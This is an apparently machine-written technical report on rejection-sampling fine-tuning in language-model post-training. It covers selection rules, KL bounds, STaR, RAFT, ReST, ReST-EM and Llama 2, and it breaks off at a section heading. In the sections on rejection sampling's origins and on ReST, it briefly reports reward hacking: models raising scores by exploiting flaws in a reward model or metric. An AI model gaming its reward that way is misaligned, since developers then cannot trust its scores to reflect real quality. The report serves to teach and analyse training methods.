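# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning in production post-training, from Llama 2 to 2026

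## How a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improves a language model using generated text. For each prompt, the developer draws several answers from a model, scores them, discards most of them and trains on the rest as if a person had written them. The method is part of post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 gave the first detailed account of its use in a production model.

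### The terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a *policy*.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training methods into three families. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on target answers. For a prompt $x$ and target $y$, it minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which raises the probability of each target token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Preference fine-tuning trains on judgements that one answer is better than another. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains on problems whose answers a program can check.

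Either a reward model or a verifier can score the answers. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer one number. People or another AI system pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the answers' scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A verifier checks correctness by matching a final answer against a known one or by running tests on code. Verifiers make mistakes too. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of training data for mathematics, points out that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct steps.

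The main alternative to rejection-sampling fine-tuning is full reinforcement learning (full RL), which keeps sampling from the policy as the policy changes and uses the scores of both good and bad answers in each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a full RL algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open-source training framework, lists four models that PPO has to maintain: the policy, a critic that estimates future reward, the reward model and a frozen reference copy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each answer against the others drawn for the same prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on a stored set of preferred and rejected answers, with no sampling during training. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes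 DPO as a logistic regression on that data. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

This report repeatedly uses two measurements, KL divergence and pass@k. KL divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from another distribution, $p$. It is the average of $\log\big(q(y)/p(y)\big)$ over answers $y$ drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

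### One round, step by step

A round starts with a set of prompts, most simply the ones used for SFT, though Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting. Before the round begins, the developer also needs a reward model to score the responses.

The next step is to sample several answers to each prompt. Lambert reports that successful implementations sample 10 to 30 or more per prompt, since choosing from too few is noisy, and use temperatures between about 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and near zero the answers would be almost identical, leaving nothing to choose between.

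The scorer rates every answer, and a selection rule picks which ones to keep. The developer then trains on the chosen prompt-answer pairs with the ordinary SFT loss and can sample from the resulting model for another round.

The method differs from full RL in that last step. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the learning as discrete, meaning that the model takes many gradient steps on one fixed batch of samples. If the model generated those samples itself, they are on-policy (drawn from the current version of the model) only at the start of fine-tuning. The loss also has no term for the rejected answers, so it makes the chosen answers more probable but does not directly penalize any particular mistake. The controlled comparisons address how close this still comes to an RL gradient.

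In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated how much the discarded answers could help in mathematics. They placed selected wrong attempts before a correct one, joined them with a fixed sentence of reflection, and trained on the whole sequence. With 100,000 problems, Llama 3 8B scored 51.4% on the competition benchmark MATH, compared with 48.5% when trained on the same correct answers alone. DeepSeekMath-7B scored 59.1%, compared with 56.2%. The combined examples are longer, so some of the gain could come from more text per problem, but another comparison makes that less likely to be the full explanation. With the number of wrong attempts held fixed, attempts that ended in different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, while repeats of the most common error gave 40.7%.

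Sampling ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means generating a million answers to keep 100,000. Tong and colleagues report generating about 35,000 answers per hour on one Nvidia A100 GPU, using a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition problems. At that rate, a million answers would take roughly 29 GPU-hours. That is little compute, but a frontier-sized model writing long chains of reasoning would need far more. Full RL also has to generate answers. When Hu and colleagues profiled PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, generation took about 80% of the training time. Rejection sampling therefore saves more on engineering than on sampling, because generation, scoring and training can run one after another as separate jobs, and nobody has to keep four models running in sync.

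### Which answers to keep

Lambert illustrates selection with five prompts and four answers to each. The table shows the rewards and what two common rules take from them.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Top answer per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
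| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules produce five training examples, and four of the five are the same. Taking the best answer per prompt keeps every prompt and gives an average reward of 0.76. Taking the best five overall raises the average to 0.78 but drops prompt 5 and uses prompt 3 twice. The average over all twenty answers is 0.51, so nearly all of the improvement comes from selecting answers at all rather than from the choice of rule. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert notes that taking the best answers overall can tilt the data towards easy prompts.

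Another reason to be cautious about ranking across prompts is that the formula $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$ depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score in the row for prompt 3 would not change how well the reward model fits its training data. High scores across a row may therefore reflect an easy prompt or just an arbitrary offset.

With a verifier, the entries are only 0 and 1, so there is no single best answer, and the usual rule is to keep every correct one. Deng and colleagues write this as $\mathcal{Y}^+(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x) : \mathrm{corr}(y) = 1\}$, where $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of sampled answers to problem $x$, sixteen of them in their experiments. Some arithmetic shows that this rule is not neutral.

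### Why easy prompts take over

Suppose each answer to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then $n$ answers include at least one correct one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and the expected number of correct answers is $np$. Here are three prompts of very different difficulty, each with $n = 16$:

| Success rate $p$ | Chance of at least one correct answer | Expected correct answers | Share of data, keeping all correct | Share of data, keeping at most one |
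|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 14.4 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3.2 | 18% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 28% | 0.32 | 2% | 12% |

If every correct answer is kept, about 80% of the data comes from the prompt that the model already answers correctly nine times in ten. Keeping at most one answer per prompt evens out the first two rows but does not help the third, because 72% of the time there is no correct answer to keep. It would take 149 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one for that prompt.

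Real datasets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Deng and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on a large set of mathematics problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. Tong and colleagues examined MetaMathQA, a widely used synthetic dataset, and found no synthetic answers for 51.1% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. The hardest problems were the largest difficulty group in that training set but received only 10.5% of the synthetic answers.

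The obvious remedy is to vary the number of draws per prompt. Tong and colleagues tried two versions. One keeps sampling until every problem has 40 correct answers. The other sets each problem's quota of correct answers in proportion to its failure rate, with at least one for every problem and up to 192 for the hardest. Both need a limit on attempts, because 40 correct answers take 2,000 draws on average at a success rate of $p = 0.02$, compared with about 44 at $p = 0.9$. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gets a similar effect by sampling in stages. Its example schedule is 2 draws per problem, then 10 and finally 100 for the harder problems.

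Sampling this heavily can help because even a small model can solve most problems if it gets enough attempts. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the model that Tong and colleagues sampled from, reached 90% pass@k on 500 MATH test problems with somewhat over 100 draws per problem. On six mathematics benchmarks, models trained on either of their difficulty-aware datasets outperformed those trained on the equal-draws version. All three datasets had about 590,000 examples, but the difficulty-aware ones took more sampling because of the hard problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can therefore differ noticeably in strength even with the same prompts and verifier, so a comparison with full RL depends on which version the experimenter ran.

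### Which model to train, and whose answers

Once the data is ready, the developer chooses which model to fine-tune. Lambert's procedure starts from the checkpoint that produced the answers, and the framework of Hu and colleagues likewise tunes the current model. The alternative is to start again from the pretrained base model, which discards the effects of earlier fine-tuning, good and bad. The model then has to learn everything again from the training data, including how to format an answer, so a few thousand selected answers are not enough on their own.

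The answers need not come from the model being trained. Lambert mentions implementations that pool answers from several models, but says there is no best practice for this yet. The mathematics papers normally use a separate teacher model. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and DeepSeekMath-7B on answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Tong and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on answers from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, so a specialist teacher can be much smaller than its student.

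The choice of which model generates the answers affects what an experiment can establish. When a model trains on its own selected answers, any gain must come from the selection and the extra training. With a stronger teacher, the gain also includes distillation, and may be mostly distillation. For example, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL was trained with reinforcement learning, so a model fine-tuned on its filtered answers picks up some of the effects of that training without having had any reinforcement learning itself.

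### Best-of-n and the distance from the original model

Best-of-n uses the same generate-and-score procedure without training the model. The system draws $n$ answers to a user's question and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert connects related techniques with the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers does the extra sampling once, for training, instead of for every user question, in the hope that a single answer from the new model will be about as good as the best of $n$ from the old one.

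Because best-of-n is so simple, its effect on the distribution of answers is open to calculation. Give every answer a rank between 0 and 1, according to how much of the policy's output scores below it. One random draw has a rank $u$ that is uniform on that interval. The highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions of rank is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

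That comes to 1.40 nats at $n = 10$ and 2.43 at $n = 30$. The growth is logarithmic, so tripling the number of samples adds only about one nat.

This expression is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Many papers had quoted it as the exact divergence. Ranks vary continuously, but a model has a discrete set of possible answers, so each answer covers a range of ranks. Merging outcomes in this way cannot increase a KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound from this principle, the data-processing inequality.

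The gap between the bound and the true divergence can be large. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The bound is close when no single answer is likely to appear twice among the $n$ draws, which is plausible for a long essay but not for a one-word reply. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single draw, as judged by the reward, at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 91% at $n = 10$ and 97% at $n = 30$.

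All of this describes best-of-n sampling, not a model fine-tuned on its output. The fine-tuned model is trained on perhaps one winning answer per prompt, for a limited number of gradient steps, and then answers prompts that were not in the training set. It may end up closer to the original policy than best-of-n is, or further away. A developer who wants to know the distance has to measure it on the trained model.

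If the rule keeps every correct answer, the kept answers to a prompt follow the original policy restricted to correct answers. Each therefore has $1/p$ times its old probability, and the divergence from the original policy is $\log(1/p)$, which is 0.11, 1.61 and 3.91 nats for the three prompts above. The model would have to change most on the hard prompts, which supply the fewest examples.

### Where the name comes from

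Rejection sampling is an old technique in computational statistics for sampling from a complicated target distribution when it is only possible to draw from a simpler one. Each draw from the simpler distribution is accepted or rejected at random, with acceptance probabilities that make the accepted samples follow the target exactly.

The technique applies to language models. The usual RL objective is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the exact solution is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. We can sample from this policy by drawing an answer from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and accepting it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. For example, prompt 3 in the table has answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. If we treat 0.9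 as the maximum and set $\beta = 0.2$, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.37, so even the worst answer is occasionally accepted.

In post-training reports, "rejection sampling" usually means keeping only the one or few answers with the highest reward, which is cruder than the statistical procedure. Liu and colleagues show that the two match in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, where only the highest-reward answer is accepted, while a very large $\beta$ accepts everything. They interpret $\beta$ as a setting for how much to trust the reward model, and object that top-k selection trusts it too much. This can lead to reward hacking, in which scores rise because the answers exploit flaws in the reward model. The cruder method does have a practical advantage. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which covers image-generating models but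 states the acceptance rule in general form, observes that useful values of $\beta$ tend to be small, so the exact method rejects nearly everything, whereas best-of-n always keeps a fixed fraction.

The term "rejection sampling" describes the verifier version more accurately, because accepting correct answers with probability 1 and wrong ones with probability 0 is rejection sampling in the strict sense. The target distribution is the policy restricted to correct answers.

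### A common method with few published details

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the "most widely used yet least documented methods in preference fine-tuning". OpenAI's WebGPT, Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, and Llama 2 all used it, but he finds no canonical implementation and no settled explanation of why it works so well. Developers seldom say which prompts they used or where the stage fell in their training sequence, and Lambert knows of no clear published settings for the fine-tuning step. He says in the lecture that nobody has produced a fully open reproduction, which puzzles him. He suspects that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

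His companion code does have a control that production reports could in principle include. For each training set selected by reward, it builds another by picking answers at random from the same pool, then compares the two fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics. If the reward-selected model does no better, selecting by reward didn't help, because of either the scorer or the pool of answers, and any improvement over the starting checkpoint came from further fine-tuning on generated text.

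## The research methods of 2022 and 2023: STaR, RAFT and ReST

Training a model on its own best attempts is older than chat assistants. In 2017 Thomas Anthony and colleagues published expert iteration, a method for game playing. A fast policy called the apprentice plays, a tree search finds better moves, and the apprentice learns to imitate them before the cycle repeats. Work on language models began with best-of-n, which OpenAI used in WebGPT (2021), a model that answered questions by browsing the web, and Anthropic used in its 2022 papers on training an assistant. The methods in this section also fine-tune the model on the selected answers.

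Two of the five, STaR and RAFT, appeared before Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and the other three came after. The models are long out of date, so their scores are useful here only for comparing conditions within an experiment.

### STaR: keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer

In March 2022 many datasets had questions and final answers but no worked reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), had a model write the reasoning itself. They name expert iteration as their inspiration. One round goes as follows:

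1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model write reasoning and an answer for each training question. The model always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each question gets a single attempt.
2. Keep the attempts that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask again. Keep the new reasoning if it ends in that answer, and store it without the hint, as if the model had needed none. Zelikman and colleagues call this *rationalization*.
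4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, and use the result to generate the next round's attempts.

Without the third step the loop eventually stalls, because a question the model never solves never supplies any training data.

Zelikman and colleagues also worked out how the procedure relates to reinforcement learning. Let $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ be the reasoning and answer that the model samples for question $x_i$, and let $y_i$ be the correct answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the total expected reward is

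$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is zero for a wrong answer, so the gradient is the SFT gradient on the correct answers alone. STaR differs from this formula by decoding greedily instead of sampling and by taking many gradient steps on one batch. GRPO, by contrast, gives below-average answers negative weight.

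The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning to give the answer directly. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger. Both STaR scores came from runs that left the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When the examples were removed, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization, barely above direct answering, and 69.9% with it.

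Rationalization helped more on some tasks than on others. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model mostly had to master each digit length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model that Zelikman and colleagues trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, hints made little difference. STaR scored 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them, while direct fine-tuning scored 5.8%. The hinted attempts that passed the filter covered only 0.5% of the training questions.

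Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing hints with more samples at a higher temperature, as nearly every later method does, but temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 gave worse models. They found that random sampling produced many more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and that training on these hurt generalization. Guessing gets about 20% on a five-option test, so a correct answer there is weak evidence of good reasoning. The starting model also has to be able to solve some problems without guessing. GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

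### RAFT: rank by reward and compare with PPO

STaR needs questions with known answers. *RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, April 2023) replaced the known answers with a reward model, which made the method usable for open-ended conversation. Each round samples $K$ answers from the current model for each of 2,048 prompts, keeps the highest-scored answer per prompt and fine-tunes the model on those answers for two epochs. The rounds continue until the reward stops rising.

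Each RAFT round used 2,048 prompts from a set of 82,147. Runs with $K = 32$ converged in 10 to 12 rounds, so they used at most about 25,000 prompts. Because the model was updated after every round, RAFT is closer to full RL than a procedure that samples answers to every prompt before training once is.

The base model was LLaMA-7B, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers in Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 75% of the time, and ran RAFT and PPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The table gives the mean reward on held-out prompts and the perplexity on the dataset's preferred answers. Lower perplexity means the model predicts those answers better.

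| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, $K = 8$ | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, $K = 32$ | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

With eight answers per prompt, RAFT roughly matched PPO on reward and had lower perplexity. With 32, it did better than PPO on both. Blinded human judges compared RAFT at $K = 32$ answers per prompt with two PPO runs on 100 prompts. They preferred RAFT by 66 to 14 (with 20 ties) over the run with the larger KL coefficient, but only by 44 to 32 (with 24 ties) over the other, a margin that could easily be chance.

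RAFT trained the whole model, but full PPO training did not fit in the memory of the eight GPUs available, so Dong and colleagues ran PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and freezes everything else. They also left PPO's sampling settings at the software package's defaults. RAFT's answers were longer, which may have pleased the judges. RAFT took about 7 hours at $K = 32$, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7. The experiment is good evidence of what a small laboratory could get from eight GPUs in 2023, but weaker evidence of how the two algorithms compare. Later studies, including one of a 2025 variant called RAFT++, set up the comparison more carefully.

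RAFT's results can also be used to check how closely a fine-tuned model's single answers match best-of-n sampling. The best of eight answers from the starting checkpoint had an average reward of 2.48, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. The RAFT models trained with $K=8$ and $K=32$ averaged 2.143 and 2.294 on single answers. Even after ten or more rounds, one answer from the trained model scored lower on average than the best of $K$ from the starting model. The gap was much larger at $K=32$, because raising $K$ from 8 to 32 increased the best-of-$K$ reward by 0.95 but the trained model's reward by only 0.15.

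### Llama 2, and Yuan and colleagues on distinct solutions

The next paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), credits Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with reranking samples by reward, and Scialom and colleagues with fine-tuning on the selected samples. The production model did not take its method from the papers in the rest of this section, which were not yet public.

In August 2023, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues were already fine-tuning Llama 2 models for *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which cites Llama 2 as an example of rejection sampling for alignment. They wanted to know how much a model's own correct solutions add to a fixed set of human-written ones.

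In "Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models" (2023), Yuan et al. fine-tuned each pretrained model on the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a calculation that failed when Python evaluated it. To remove near-duplicates, they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, treating the same equations in a different order as a different list. They added the remaining solutions to the human-written data and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the combined set, in a single round.

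| | LLaMA-7B | Llama 2 7B | LLaMA-13B | Llama 2 13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT on human solutions | 35.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy with the model's own solutions added | 41.7% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| Correct solutions per question | 53.3 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
| Distinct correct solutions per question | 5.25 | 5.19 | 5.26 | 5.29 | 2.78 |

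The largest model, at 33B, had by far the most correct solutions but gained nothing. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since the model had trained on the same questions and kept reproducing much the same solution. Although 89 of its 100 attempts were correct, it had only about half as many distinct solutions as the other models. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 raised its distinct solutions to 4.77 per question, but the researchers did not search for the best temperature because sampling from the model was slow.

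Another experiment supports the explanation. Pooling solutions from all five models raised the 33B model's score to 57.9%, so the model had room to improve, but its own samples contained little that was new. The four smaller models supplied nearly all the variety, since only 6.5% of the pooled solutions came from the 33B model alone.

Memorization may be only part of the explanation. Solutions pooled from the four smaller models did not improve LLaMA-65B, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models have already learned more of this reasoning in pretraining. The smaller models also benefited from other models' solutions. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% when trained on pooled solutions from the 7B and 13B models, a gain of 13.4 points over SFT, compared with 5.8 points when trained on its own solutions alone. Several of the other models were stronger, so part of the additional gain is distillation.

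Drawing more samples had diminishing returns. For LLaMA-7B, the number of distinct solutions per question was 1.17 with one draw, 2.20 with 12 and 5.25 with 100. Keeping duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them, but training took much longer. Sampling 100 solutions to every question took about 10 GPU-hours for the smallest model and about 4,300 for the 65B model.

### ReST: sample once, filter several times

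Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted the first version of *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* on 17 August 2023. They aimed to get more use out of each batch of samples, and tested the idea on machine translation.

In ReST's outer loop, the Grow step, the current model generates many translations of each source sentence, and the developer adds them to the original human translations. A reward model called Metric X scores every translation without a human reference. In the inner loop, the Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the translations that score above a threshold $\tau$. The next Improve step fine-tunes the resulting model on the same samples, filtered with a higher threshold. It uses a lower learning rate because the filtered dataset is smaller and a model can quickly overfit a small dataset. The thresholds came from the sequence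 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. After the last Improve step, the outer loop repeats and the newly trained model generates another batch of translations.

The filtered data can be used with any offline RL loss, meaning one that works on a fixed dataset. Gulcehre and colleagues compared several, and the ordinary SFT loss worked best.

On IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English benchmark, the average rewards (rescaled to run from 0 to 100) were as follows:

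| Training | Average reward | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human translations | 70.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

The second row is a rare control in which the model trains on its own output with no selection. This adds 1.0 point. Four rounds of filtering add another 5.9, so most of the improvement depends on selecting by reward, although the filtered model also had more fine-tuning. Drawing new samples from the improved model adds a further 5.3 points on this dataset, but only 0.8 on an internal dataset of web text.

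The PPO result is harder to interpret. PPO trains directly on the reward, yet it raised the reward by only 0.7 points. Gulcehre and colleagues report that with two other translation metrics, PPO quickly learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. It should therefore have been able to raise Metric X further, so I would suspect a weak PPO setup before concluding that filtering is that much better. The rewards in the table also come from the same model that selected the training data, but human raters preferred ReST's translations to those of the supervised baseline, so the gain is unlikely to be purely reward hacking.

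*ReST-RL* (2025), tested mainly on code, uses the ReST name for a different procedure. Reward filtering selects partial answers as starting points, and the model then samples new continuations and trains on them with online RL instead of imitating the filtered text.

### ReST-EM: the same loop as expectation-maximization

In December 2023, another Google DeepMind team simplified ReST and gave it a firmer theoretical basis. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a verifier instead of a reward model. The verifier gives every correct answer the same score, so a rising threshold is unnecessary. The team called the result ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is unobserved.

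The derivation introduces a variable $O$ that equals 1 when an answer is good, and lets the probability of $O = 1$ given a prompt $x$ and answer $y$ be proportional to the reward. Training should raise the overall probability of a good answer, $p(O=1 \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,p(O=1 \mid x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Summing over every possible answer is impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore bring in a second distribution over answers, $q$, and apply Jensen's inequality to get a lower bound:

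$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(O=1 \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, p_\theta\big].$$

The algorithm raises the bound in two alternating steps.

**The E-step** holds the model fixed and finds the best $q$, which is proportional to $p(O=1 \mid x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)$. With rewards of 0 and 1, this $q$ is the policy restricted to correct answers, which is also the target of rejection sampling with a verifier.

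**The M-step** holds $q$ fixed and updates the model's parameters $\theta$. Only the KL term depends on $\theta$, and minimizing it means maximizing the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from $q$, which is supervised fine-tuning on the answers that passed the filter.

Neither step can lower the bound if both are exact, which requires unlimited samples and a perfect fit. This guarantee covers only the training prompts, not new problems.

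Written as one objective, round $t$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^t}(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta^t$ is the model from the previous round and stays fixed while $\theta$ changes. In standard RL, the samples would come from $\theta$ itself and change with every update. Singh and colleagues identify this as the key difference.

The objective above weights prompts differently from the derivation. In the E-step, $q$ is a probability distribution for each prompt, so every prompt has equal weight. Normalizing $q$ requires dividing by the model's success rate on that prompt, and the objective omits this division. Easy prompts therefore get extra weight, which Singh and colleagues limited by keeping at most 10 solutions per problem. They drew 32 solutions per math problem, so with this cap a prompt with a 90% success rate outweighs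 one with a 2% success rate by about 16 to 1 instead of 45 to 1.

### Where later rounds stopped helping

Singh and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. They sampled 64 programs for each programming problem and used test cases to determine which were correct.

Training accuracy rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, most of the test improvement came in the first round, and the largest model went from 41.0% in the second round to 41.9% in the third. A second round of training on APPS lowered test results on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had less than a third as many training problems as MATH.

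Three rounds also use three times as many samples as one, so the small gains on MATH might have come from the extra data. To check, they drew three times as many solutions from the original model and trained once. That gave 40.3%, below both the second and third rounds. With the same total number of samples, resampling from an improved model over three rounds scored 1.6 points higher. This is suggestive at best, because they ran the comparison only once. They also report elsewhere that training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they attribute to possible noise in fine-tuning.

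Unlike in the results of Yuan and colleagues, the gain did not shrink as models got larger. On MATH it was 5.94 points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest, and on APPS it was 5.6 and 6.4. These differences are too small to establish that larger models gain more. One plausible reason the gain persisted is that the first round sampled from a pretrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. That model had not been fine-tuned on human solutions to the same questions, so it had fewer memorized solutions to repeat. MATH is also harder than GSM8K and leaves more room for improvement.

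Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions and compared training on one human-written solution per question with training on one model-generated solution. The model-generated solutions gave better results, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would write anyway. They also measured pass@k and found that the fine-tuned model beat the original at every $k$ they tried, usually by the most at $k=1$. Later work, such as B-STaR, tracked how the variety of a model's answers changes over repeated rounds.

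### Restart or continue, hint or resample

The five methods share a basic loop but differ in which answers they keep and which model they train on them:

| Method | Answers kept | Model fine-tuned | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Correct, including hinted retries | Original pretrained model | Until accuracy levels off; 16 on addition |
| RAFT | Highest reward for each prompt | Current model | About 10 to 18 |
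| Yuan and colleagues | Correct, one per distinct list of equations | Original pretrained model | 1 |
| ReST | Above a rising reward threshold | Current model | 1 or 2 Grow steps, each with several Improve steps |
| ReST-EM | Correct, at most 10 per problem | Original pretrained model | Up to 3 |

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the pretrained model each round with continuing from the last round's model, using a PaLM 2 model for code. The two gave similar scores on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval. Continuing seems to make a model more specialized in its training problems, which favours restarting when the aim is one skill and the pretrained model already has the others. A reason to continue in RAFT was that its starting model had learned from human examples how to behave in a conversation.

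The papers also disagree about how to get correct answers to hard questions. Zelikman and colleagues preferred hints because random sampling let in faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and rejected hints because, in preliminary experiments, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but wrong steps. Differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-J could solve only 3.1% of GSM8K with worked examples in its prompt, so more of its correct answers would have been lucky, whereas PaLM 2 could often find a real solution given enough attempts. This is a guess, because neither team compared hints and sampling across models of different strength.

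## Llama 2 in 2023: rejection sampling first, PPO last

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, both as a pretrained model and as Llama 2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation. Meta first trained Llama 2-Chat with SFT, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce five more versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It trained the first four with rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone and added PPO in the fifth. Touvron and colleagues call both methods reinforcement learning, so they label the first four versions RLHF even though these used no PPO.

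### Comparisons instead of written answers

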